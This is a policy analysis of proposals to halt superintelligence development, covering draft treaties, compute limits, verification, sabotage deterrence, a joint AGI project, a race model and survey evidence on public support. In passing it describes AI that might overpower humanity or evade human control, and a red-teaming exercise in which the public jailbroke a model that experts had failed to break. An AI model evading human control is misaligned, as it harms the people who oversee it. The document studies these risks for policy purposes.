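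The limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites fits these thresholds. At a realistic but optimistic rate of use, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into declared facilities, where the owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The legal limit is therefore far below the size anyone could reliably detect from outside, and enforcing it would depend heavily on sales records, compulsory reports and informers.

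The draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. National agencies would penalise researchers who broke the rules, while American and Chinese officials would interview specialists, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Monitoring 5,000 people is feasible, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

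If diplomacy and sanctions failed to end a violation, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The other parties would promise not to treat such an action as aggression. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. The other parties could still act against it afterwards.

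In the conference version of July 2026, Scher and colleagues still say that the political will for a halt does not exist, so they sketch a hypothetical path in six stages. The two heads of state would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would follow. In the third stage, the two governments would negotiate the ban and test ways of verifying it, and the ban would begin in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

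This gradual approach is more realistic than an immediate ban, but it conflicts with their warning about delay. Each year spent building confidence would leave inspectors with more chips to find and developers with better algorithms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier variant on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against starting with smaller steps for much the same reason.

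### The argument for prohibition

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) argued that AI companies knew their systems might be extremely dangerous but could not stop racing each other, so the race would probably continue unless regulation ended it. Its draft treaty has the same ceiling as MIRI's, 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require safety regulation above 10²¹ FLOP. It is stricter than MIRI's about existing systems, because states would have to prohibit the possession and use of models above the ceiling as well as their development. By MIRI's count, that would have outlawed at least 50 models by mid-2025.

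Scher and colleagues base their case largely on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A model's behaviour emerges from automated training rather than from code written line by line, and nobody can yet inspect a trained model well enough to know what it would do in unfamiliar situations. Developers can correct an error in a weak system, but they might not get the chance with one capable of overpowering humanity. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce such a system, so developers would have to stop well short of it. Because one reckless developer anywhere could endanger everyone, the halt would have to be worldwide.

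Someone can accept all of this and still doubt the treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, into its component claims. Their call for a treaty depends on the claims that superintelligence is dangerous, that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that states must adopt it now. They argue for the last two far less fully than for the first.

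Scher and colleagues respond to three alternatives to a halt. They argue that waiting could make a halt harder, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control what people run as well as what they train. They also argue that better defences may not be enough, because some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop. Some AI companies hope that AI systems will solve alignment themselves. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, since the systems doing the research might be untrustworthy.

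These replies make a stronger case that the alternatives might fail than that the treaty would succeed. The same is true of their repeated point that no other industry would accept a 10% chance of human extinction. A risk anywhere near that high would justify drastic action if it worked. But a treaty would create new risks if it collapsed after some states had given up their lead, or if it set off a war over a suspected data centre.

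### Legal definitions and better algorithms

A treaty that forbids superintelligence has to define it. Miotti's draft defines it as AI that exceeds human performance "in most or all domains", a phrase that a court could argue over for years. The MIRI draft defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test a system for that ability.

The MIRI draft avoids this vagueness with a legal presumption. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to prove how much compute it used. This is a sensible solution for training runs, but the rules on research are still vague, because they forbid work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Improving a medical diagnosis program would be legal, but a more efficient training method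 discovered in the process might not be. The technical body could change which research is forbidden at any time, subject to the council's veto.

Under the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent, but acknowledge that nobody has settled whether it is constitutional. The question came up in 1979, when *The Progressive* planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped its case against the magazine before the Supreme Court could rule.

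Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a compute limit. According to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train a model with the capability that the treaty forbids in a week, without a permit. A single breakthrough can bring this forward. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven.

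Miotti's yearly reviews could lower the threshold to compensate, but if progress continued at the same pace, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to avoid this, so the compute limit would depend on their most intrusive measure to stay useful. If the restrictions slowed progress without stopping it, the treaty would remain effective for longer, but not indefinitely. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing power, in which case the chip controls would offer little protection.

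### Surveillance and concentrated power

Critics worry that a ban would give governments the means to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

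This argument is more convincing if superintelligence is near. If companies are a few years from building it, temporary surveillance of AI researchers may be a small sacrifice. If they are decades away, or if the current approach will never produce it, people would lose freedoms to prevent something that was not about to happen. A government could also keep these powers for decades, and an authoritarian one could use researcher interviews and whistleblower files for its own purposes. The proposed safeguards would work best in countries that already have independent courts and a free press.

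### Racing, cheating and the chance of catastrophe

Even if governments accepted all these drawbacks, each would still have to worry that others were cheating. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the fear of cheating interacts with the fear of catastrophe.

Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or halt. If both halt, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4. Whether one or both race, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case each gets −100 instead.

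If its rival halts, a state can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, from racing and 5 from halting. Racing is therefore the better choice only if 10 − 110*p* is greater than 5, so *p* must be below 5/110, or about 4.5%.

If a state's rival races, the state can expect 4 − 104*p* by racing too and −100*p* by halting, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. Racing is better by 4 − 4*p*, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Halting alone doesn't protect the state, because the rival can still cause the catastrophe.

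| Chance of catastrophe | Race while the rival halts | Halt while the rival races | Both race | Both halt | How sure a state must be that its rival is halting before it should halt too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | −1 | 3.0 | 5 | No certainty is enough |
| 5% | 4.5 | −5 | −1.2 | 5 | 88% |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | −6.4 | 5 | 38% |
| 25% | −17.5 | −25 | −22 | 5 | 12% |

Below 4.5%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both halted. Above 4.5%, a mutual halt and a mutual race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Two governments that both greatly fear superintelligence can therefore still end up racing to build it.

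This is why verification matters even to people who fear catastrophe. If *q* is the probability that the rival is really halting, a state should halt when *q*(110*p* − 5) is greater than (1 − *q*)(4 − 4*p*), the formula behind the last column of the table. A government that puts the risk at 25% would halt on fairly weak evidence that its rival had halted, but one that puts it at 5% would need to be nearly certain. Good inspections are therefore most useful for persuading moderately worried governments.

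The example also shows how two sensible people can reach opposite conclusions about a treaty. Someone who puts *p* at 1% will think that a state should race even if it is sure its rival has stopped, while someone who puts it at 10% will think that racing is self-destructive even for the winner. Published estimates fall on both sides of the 4.5% threshold. Scher and colleagues cite many experts who put the risk of extinction around 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale disaster. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower figure. All these estimates are judgements, and the threshold would change if the payoffs did.

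Governments may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 1% and the other at 20%, the first will race, and the second will do better by racing too. Inspections would not change the first government's mind, but penalties might. If sanctions cut the lone racer's prize from 10 to 5, a government whose rival halts would no longer do better by racing, at any level of risk.

Among other simplifications, the model has each state decide only once and treats two racers as no more dangerous than one. If competition made both sides cut corners, halting alone could be worthwhile. For example, if one racer brings a 10% risk and two bring 15%, a state facing a racing rival could expect a payoff of −10 from halting and −11.6 from racing.

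The MIRI draft is weak on inspections, where confidence matters most in the example. Any party could request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would let a simple majority of a 15-member council order an inspection, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. This rule would be much better for catching violations by a superpower, but much harder for a superpower to accept. Under the MIRI draft, the two countries would rely mainly on their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them.

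Some violations could go undetected even in a host country that cooperates. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) acknowledged that verification is difficult, particularly telling benign AI work from dangerous work. Scher and colleagues concede in the draft's notes that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI without much risk of discovery. They put more trust in detecting large projects, which need many people and chips, and in whistleblowers, to whom other states would offer asylum.

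### Lost benefits and no agreed way out

A halt would also postpone any benefits of more capable AI. To limit this loss, the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models and would encourage specialised AI for purposes such as drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP for projects it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles. More capable general-purpose systems would still be delayed, potentially for decades. If those systems would have sped up medical research, some people would die of diseases that faster research might have cured.

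The drawbacks of a halt therefore depend largely on how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest conditions for ending the halt, including several years of success in alignment research, expert consensus on methods for aligning superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But the treaty text includes none of these conditions and gives the agreement unlimited duration.

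In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how comparable treaties end, including agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified how the parties would recognise that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit clauses mostly deal with states that want to leave early. An AI treaty would need a new kind of provision because most of its supporters want to build advanced AI eventually, whereas states did not sign the Biological Weapons Convention hoping to develop better biological weapons later.

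Finke grades possible conditions for ending a halt by how well they track the danger, how easily states could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify but is poor evidence that AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger best, but experts would have to agree on what counts as enough. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence about the safety of more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident deliberately.

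A technical test could also be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that ended the halt based on the first result would have ended it too early.

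Finke's solution is to impose the compute limit first and settle the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A limit that expires unless it is extended has a serious flaw, because a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. The MIRI draft has the opposite problem, since either the United States or China could keep the halt in place forever by refusing to relax it. Negotiators would have to decide whether they were more afraid of a deadlock ending the restrictions too soon or keeping them too long. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase, which would reduce a single holdout's power but leave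 open who gets to be in the group.

The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft, because a country outside the treaty could suddenly acquire enough chips to compete. The fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so signatories would need to be able to leave that quickly to stay ahead. But the same short notice would help a signatory that wanted to leave and race. To address this, the MIRI draft would require a departing state to surrender its chips, though a government that has decided to race has little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT.

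### A joint project

One alternative is for states to build advanced AI together. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to build the AI and forbid any other frontier training on their territory. With no competitor close behind, the project could slow down at dangerous moments, and even a few months' delay might be valuable.

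The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so four founders could block a major decision. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The founders would also divide the encrypted model among themselves, if technically possible, so that no single country could take it.

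Forethought's paper tentatively supports the project but lists several drawbacks. The project would concentrate power more than private competition does, its bureaucracy might make dangerous mistakes, and leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The paper accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over how it arrives.

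Scher and colleagues would not accept that trade, because they argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI and that a committee of governments would not know either. They include a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending a halt, so they object mainly to building it before the safety problems are solved. Finke objects on political grounds that a global project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any of the states that created it, which gives each of them a reason to hesitate.

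In the race example, the project would replace several racers with one and might lower *p* by giving that racer time to be careful. It would do much less good if China stayed out and raced against it. If China joined later, it would be entering an organisation in which the United States already held most of the votes. Countries outside the project that stopped frontier training would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. That is a decent offer for a small country, but probably not for one that thinks it could build AGI itself.

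### Deterrence by sabotage

The deterrence theory that Hatz's review mentions comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*, the strategy combines the threat of sabotage with security measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and with investment in American chip manufacturing. Varun Krovi, the fund's director, called it the "most implementable approach yet", but his praise is hardly independent, because *Superintelligence Strategy* came from the Center for AI Safety.

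One practical advantage of threatening sabotage is that states can do it without first agreeing on a treaty text. The threat could also change the incentives in the race example in the same way as sanctions. If it halved a lone racer's expected prize, a government would no longer gain by racing while its rival halted, even if it saw no risk of catastrophe.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but preventive sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must first find the project and judge that it has become too dangerous. This is the same verification problem that a treaty faces, but without inspectors to help. A false alarm could lead to an attack on an ordinary data centre, and a hidden project would escape sabotage. The Chinese government might also see the plan to expand American chip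 manufacturing as the kind of pursuit of dominance that the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent.

Iran's nuclear programme suggests that sabotage delays a determined effort but may not end it. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, but Iran later built up its stockpile of highly enriched uranium before the airstrikes of 2025. An AI project might recover more quickly if its staff had kept a copy of the model elsewhere.

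Scher and colleagues also rely on the threat of sabotage, but they propose that states agree beforehand on what justifies it. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed. States would also promise not to retaliate, but a government that had just lost a data centre to an airstrike might break that promise.

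## What surveys and survey experiments show about public support

Governments would find it easier to admit inspectors or halt AI development if their voters wanted them to. Most pollsters, however, have asked about AI regulation in general. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of surveys, found general support for regulating AI and for governing it internationally. Researchers have to make people choose to find out which arrangement they would prefer and what they would give up for it.

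### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied support for AI regulation with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals. A proposal would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one from each pair, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

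Because the proposals' features varied at random, differences in how often proposals won measure the features' effects. Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of roughly 12 points. Both would have won half the time if people had been indifferent to the purpose. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large, at 2.9 points each, or roughly 51.5% against 48.5%.

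These percentages include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice between them could not show a preference for safety or innovation. Dividing the gap by the remaining 57% gives the result for pairs with different purposes, about 61% for safety and 39% for innovation. By the same calculation, respondents preferred international rules to national ones by about 53% to 47%.

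Safety also outweighed the other two features combined. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that national safety rules developed by companies would win about 53% of the time, compared with 47% for international innovation rules developed by governments. The most popular combination, international safety rules developed by governments, would win about 59% of the time, and the least popular, national innovation rules developed by companies, about 41%.

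The averages hide large differences between countries. The table gives each preference in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a result too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
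| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, so the preference for international rules comes entirely from the other five countries. This is awkward for supporters of international oversight, who most need China and the United States to take part. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the result with research on trade and environmental politics, where people's views tend to reflect their country's competitive position.

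The estimates imply that Chinese respondents would choose a safety proposal developed by governments about 58% of the time if it were national and 54% if it were international. Americans would choose either version about 60% of the time. Many people in both countries therefore seem willing to accept international rules if the rules are about safety, but making them international gains no support. The Chinese figures need some caution because people in an authoritarian state may hesitate to tell a survey company that their government should share its authority.

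The Indian figures are less precise than the sample size suggests. Only about 5% of the Indian respondents had a low level of education, so Dynata gave some of them more than 17 times the average weight to match the population. Without the weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China.

### How firm these preferences are

Support for regulating AI was much clearer than support for any particular form of regulation. Asked whether AI requires regulation, respondents averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale. The lowest country average was 4.8, in India. Changing a proposal from national to international raised its rating by only 0.06 points, and changing its purpose from innovation to safety raised it by 0.22. Even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint.

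The order of the questions also mattered. Each person answered three sets of questions in random order, and the preference for governments over firms was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets than in the first. It averaged only 2.9 points overall, so it must have been close to zero in the first set. Respondents may have formed their view while answering, which would suggest that many had no settled opinion beforehand about who should write the rules. The preference for international rules was also nearly 3 points stronger in the third set than in the first.

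Some possible problems mattered less. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed. Respondents also chose the first proposal 56% of the time. This tendency influenced their choices about as much as the difference between safety and innovation, but it cancels out because every feature appeared equally often in both positions.

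People's views on AI and on international cooperation predicted their choices better than their politics did. Those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while left and right differed little. People willing to give up some national sovereignty to solve global problems preferred international rules, but those unwilling had almost no preference. In an exploratory comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. If officials resemble the first group, they may underestimate how much the wider public cares about safety.

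The biggest limitation for the debate about superintelligence is that the experiment was about AI in the workplace (call centres), policing (facial recognition) and warfare (attack drones). None of the proposals would have limited how capable AI could become. The introduction described international regulation as "rules agreed internationally by many countries" and did not mention inspectors, sanctions or a halt.

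Warfare is probably the closest of the three subjects to superintelligence, because both pose dangers that cross borders. The preference for international rules was 5 points for warfare, compared with about 2 for the workplace and policing. A survey about superintelligence might therefore find more support for international rules. But even on warfare, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

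### Two American polls on superhuman AI

Two American polls came closer to the subject. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette conducted one for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) says it surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm told respondents that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that it might follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

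Respondents then rated reasons for and against building superhuman AI. About two-thirds considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build it, and about as many considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. Overall, 64% opposed development under current conditions. This includes 30% who said nobody should ever develop it, so about 34% would allow it once it was safe. Another 16% were ambivalent, and 16% would let development continue, either through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

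The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the condition attached to the 64% in one place as proof that the technology is safe and controllable, and in another as scientific agreement that it is. Good evidence might be enough for scientists to agree, even if proof is impossible. Negotiators would have to settle on one version before they could write a treaty's exit clause, and the 64% figure does not show which one the public would support.

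The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the poll together with the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. FLI president Max Tegmark said in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it includes people who were ambivalent or unsure and the roughly 11% who were content for companies to build superhuman AI through normal business processes. The 64% is therefore a much fairer measure of opposition.

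Respondents could also choose who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators a very close second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies developing the technology fourth. The ranking is encouraging for supporters of international oversight, but the published results don't show whether respondents had in mind a scientific organisation that advises governments or one that can shut down a data centre.

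The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American organisation that researches and polls opinion on AI, ran the other poll on 10 and 11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (AIPI, 2026) reports that the poll questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. The stated margin of error of 4.2 points covers only chance variation. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but people who join such panels may also differ in ways that weights do not capture.

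AIPI asked voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban by 66% to 21%. The standards would require companies to prevent their models from helping to create biological weapons or evading human control. Under no regulation, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. The ban would apply to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

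### Why a ban does well in one poll and badly in another

In AIPI's results, the share of Americans choosing a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. This may explain why 64% opposed development in October 2025 but only 21% chose a ban in June 2026, and it is a simpler explanation than the public turning against a ban. The institute also asked about local data centres, using the same wording for the ban each time.

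| What voters could choose instead of a ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI with no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| More powerful AI with mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| A local data centre with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| A local data centre with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, almost the same as FLI's 64%. FLI's respondents had similarly limited choices. They could favour building superhuman AI only once it was safe, but the published categories do not include building it under strict rules from the start. The 64% therefore probably includes many people who would accept mandatory standards.

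The two bans also start at different capability levels. FLI asked about AI far beyond the best human performance, whereas AIPI's ban would have applied to anything more powerful than existing systems. Someone could sensibly support the first but oppose the second because they want companies to release a slightly better model next year.

In AIPI's survey, 66% of respondents preferred standards to a ban, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At least 48% must have held both views, which shows that the two are compatible. These voters apparently regard "not until you can control it" as a strict safety standard. A campaigner could describe them as supporters of a conditional prohibition, and a company could describe them as opponents of a ban.

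Agree-or-disagree questions also let people support several policies at once. In the FLI poll, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and at least as many supported regulating it like software. At least 28% must have supported both, even though regulating AI like software would not pause it. A politician can learn more from AIPI's forced-choice questions about which policy voters would accept in place of another.

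The results of forced-choice questions still depend on which alternatives the pollster offers. Few opponents of AI regulation want no rules at all, so the 78% to 8% result exaggerates how isolated they are. When the alternatives were more moderate, about three times as many voters chose them. Voluntary government review of new models won 22%, against 65% for compulsory review, and company-led safety standards won 24%, against 62% for government-led ones. Binding government rules still won easily in both comparisons.

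Sponsors also influence what readers notice. One heading in the AI Policy Institute's report claims that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but the same report shows 61% of Republicans supporting government-led standards and 49% supporting coordination with allies. The institute published its full question wording, though, which lets readers check such claims. Bryson Gillette was less careful with its numbers. Its summary puts support for continuing to develop expert-level AI under current conditions at just under one in ten, but a later page gives 17%.

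### Direct questions and trade-offs

Americans put safety first in both the conjoint experiment and the AIPI poll. In the experiment, when the two proposals had different purposes, Americans chose safety over innovation by about 65% to 35%. When AIPI asked whether policy should focus on safety review or on the opportunities of AI, 69% chose safety review, 19% chose opportunities, and the rest were unsure.

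The results of the AIPI poll and the experiment differ much more on who should be in charge. In the poll, voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, but Americans in the experiment chose government over company rules by only about 52% to 48%. AIPI's voters supported coordinating with allies on standards by 55% to 26%, while Americans in the experiment were almost evenly split between international and national rules.

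Part of the difference probably comes from the subject and the sample. AIPI asked likely voters about standards for the most advanced AI, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked adults about particular uses of it. The method probably matters too. AIPI asked about one issue at a time, so even a mild preference decided the answer. In the experiment, people had to weigh that preference against safety, and most gave it little weight. When AIPI asked about coordination with allies, it offered no national alternative, so voters could support coordination without ranking it above American rules.

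The 55% is therefore better read as evidence that voters would tolerate coordination if it served another purpose they cared about. Safety is the most likely one, since it did well in every survey described here. A government considering an international agreement should not treat the figure as a majority for giving up national control.

### Trust in companies

The public in the United States and Britain mostly does not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, which gives it more reason to want an international body. The Future of Life Institute cites an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. It also cites a Quinnipiac University poll from the same month, in which 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

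British attitudes appear to be similar. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults. Only 9% trusted tech company chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. That question was about executives, whom people may trust less than the companies they run.

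People who distrust companies do not always trust governments. GovAI found only low to moderate trust in either to manage AI well. In the seven-country survey, people generally trusted technology companies more than their own government, particularly in India and South Africa. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by companies. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may favour private authority where the state is less able to govern complex technology. On average across the seven countries, though, even respondents who trusted technology companies slightly preferred government rules.

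Opinion also seems to vary with knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current systems can do and found that 72% of the best-informed opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the least informed. The least-informed group was the only one to rank technology companies first when asked who should decide. But self-described experts and people working in the industry were more open to company involvement, and 52% of those working in AI supported unrestricted development. The survey cannot show whether knowledge changed anyone's mind.

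### Support for a treaty

None of these results measures support for a treaty with inspectors and penalties. AIPI's question about allies is the nearest American equivalent, but it leaves out China. Another AIPI poll suggests why including China could be difficult. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) describes a poll of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June 2026. Two-thirds prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries, while 21% preferred faster innovation. Respondents also favored restricting sales of advanced chips when national security required it, by 64% to 25%.

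Voters with these priorities might welcome a treaty that stopped China from building superintelligence but be less keen on the MIRI draft's requirement that a Chinese inspector approve training runs in American data centres. A poll that mentioned only one of these provisions could easily produce a majority for or against such a treaty.

British polls have found large majorities for strict rules, but the published figures don't measure support for a treaty. In the YouGov survey that Perrigo reported, 60% favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. The campaign group ControlAI commissioned another YouGov poll. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% supported halting the quick development of superintelligence, 74% supported giving Britain's AI safety institute regulatory powers and 71% supported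 a licensing system. The word "quick" makes the 73% hard to interpret, because someone who wanted slower development could agree as readily as someone who wanted none.

A British ban on superintelligence would do little to stop its development in the United States or China. British respondents who want a ban might therefore also support a treaty, but they might change their minds if Britain had to stop development while other countries continued. In the seven-country experiment, British respondents preferred international to national rules by only 3.4 points.

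Finke considers public support for limiting AI development plausible in the United States and Britain but finds little data for most countries. Even the seven-country experiment did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, whose chip industries would be central to any agreement based on counting chips.

Support for a halt also doesn't mean that people expect one. In the FLI poll, 67% thought someone would develop superhuman AI, and only 23% thought governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. People can support a halt in a survey without considering its drawbacks, especially if they doubt it will happen. A better survey would describe those drawbacks, such as slower medical research or foreign inspectors at American companies, and vary whether China takes part.

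### What experts think

Surveys of AI researchers have focused on forecasts. The 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, for example, asked them about the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their answers don't show how many would support a treaty, because a researcher who fears disaster may think a treaty would fail or make the race more secretive, and one who considers disaster unlikely may still want inspections as a precaution.

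Finke proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they believe in and which remedies they find most promising for each. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but thinks the survey might reveal unexpected common ground between experts in the two countries. The results would help negotiators decide what an international agreement should prevent and when it could end. To measure support for such an agreement, the survey would also have to ask experts whether they would accept particular limits on their own research.

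## Open letters, resignations and protests

Surveys have not established whether AI researchers would accept limits on their own work. Some researchers have answered publicly by signing letters and, in one prominent case, by resigning. Politicians, celebrities and protesters have also made declarations. A signature is good evidence of what the signer will support in public, but much weaker evidence of how many others agree. The declarations of 2025 and 2026 also asked for quite different things.

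### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By 3 November the total had passed 65,000, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025).

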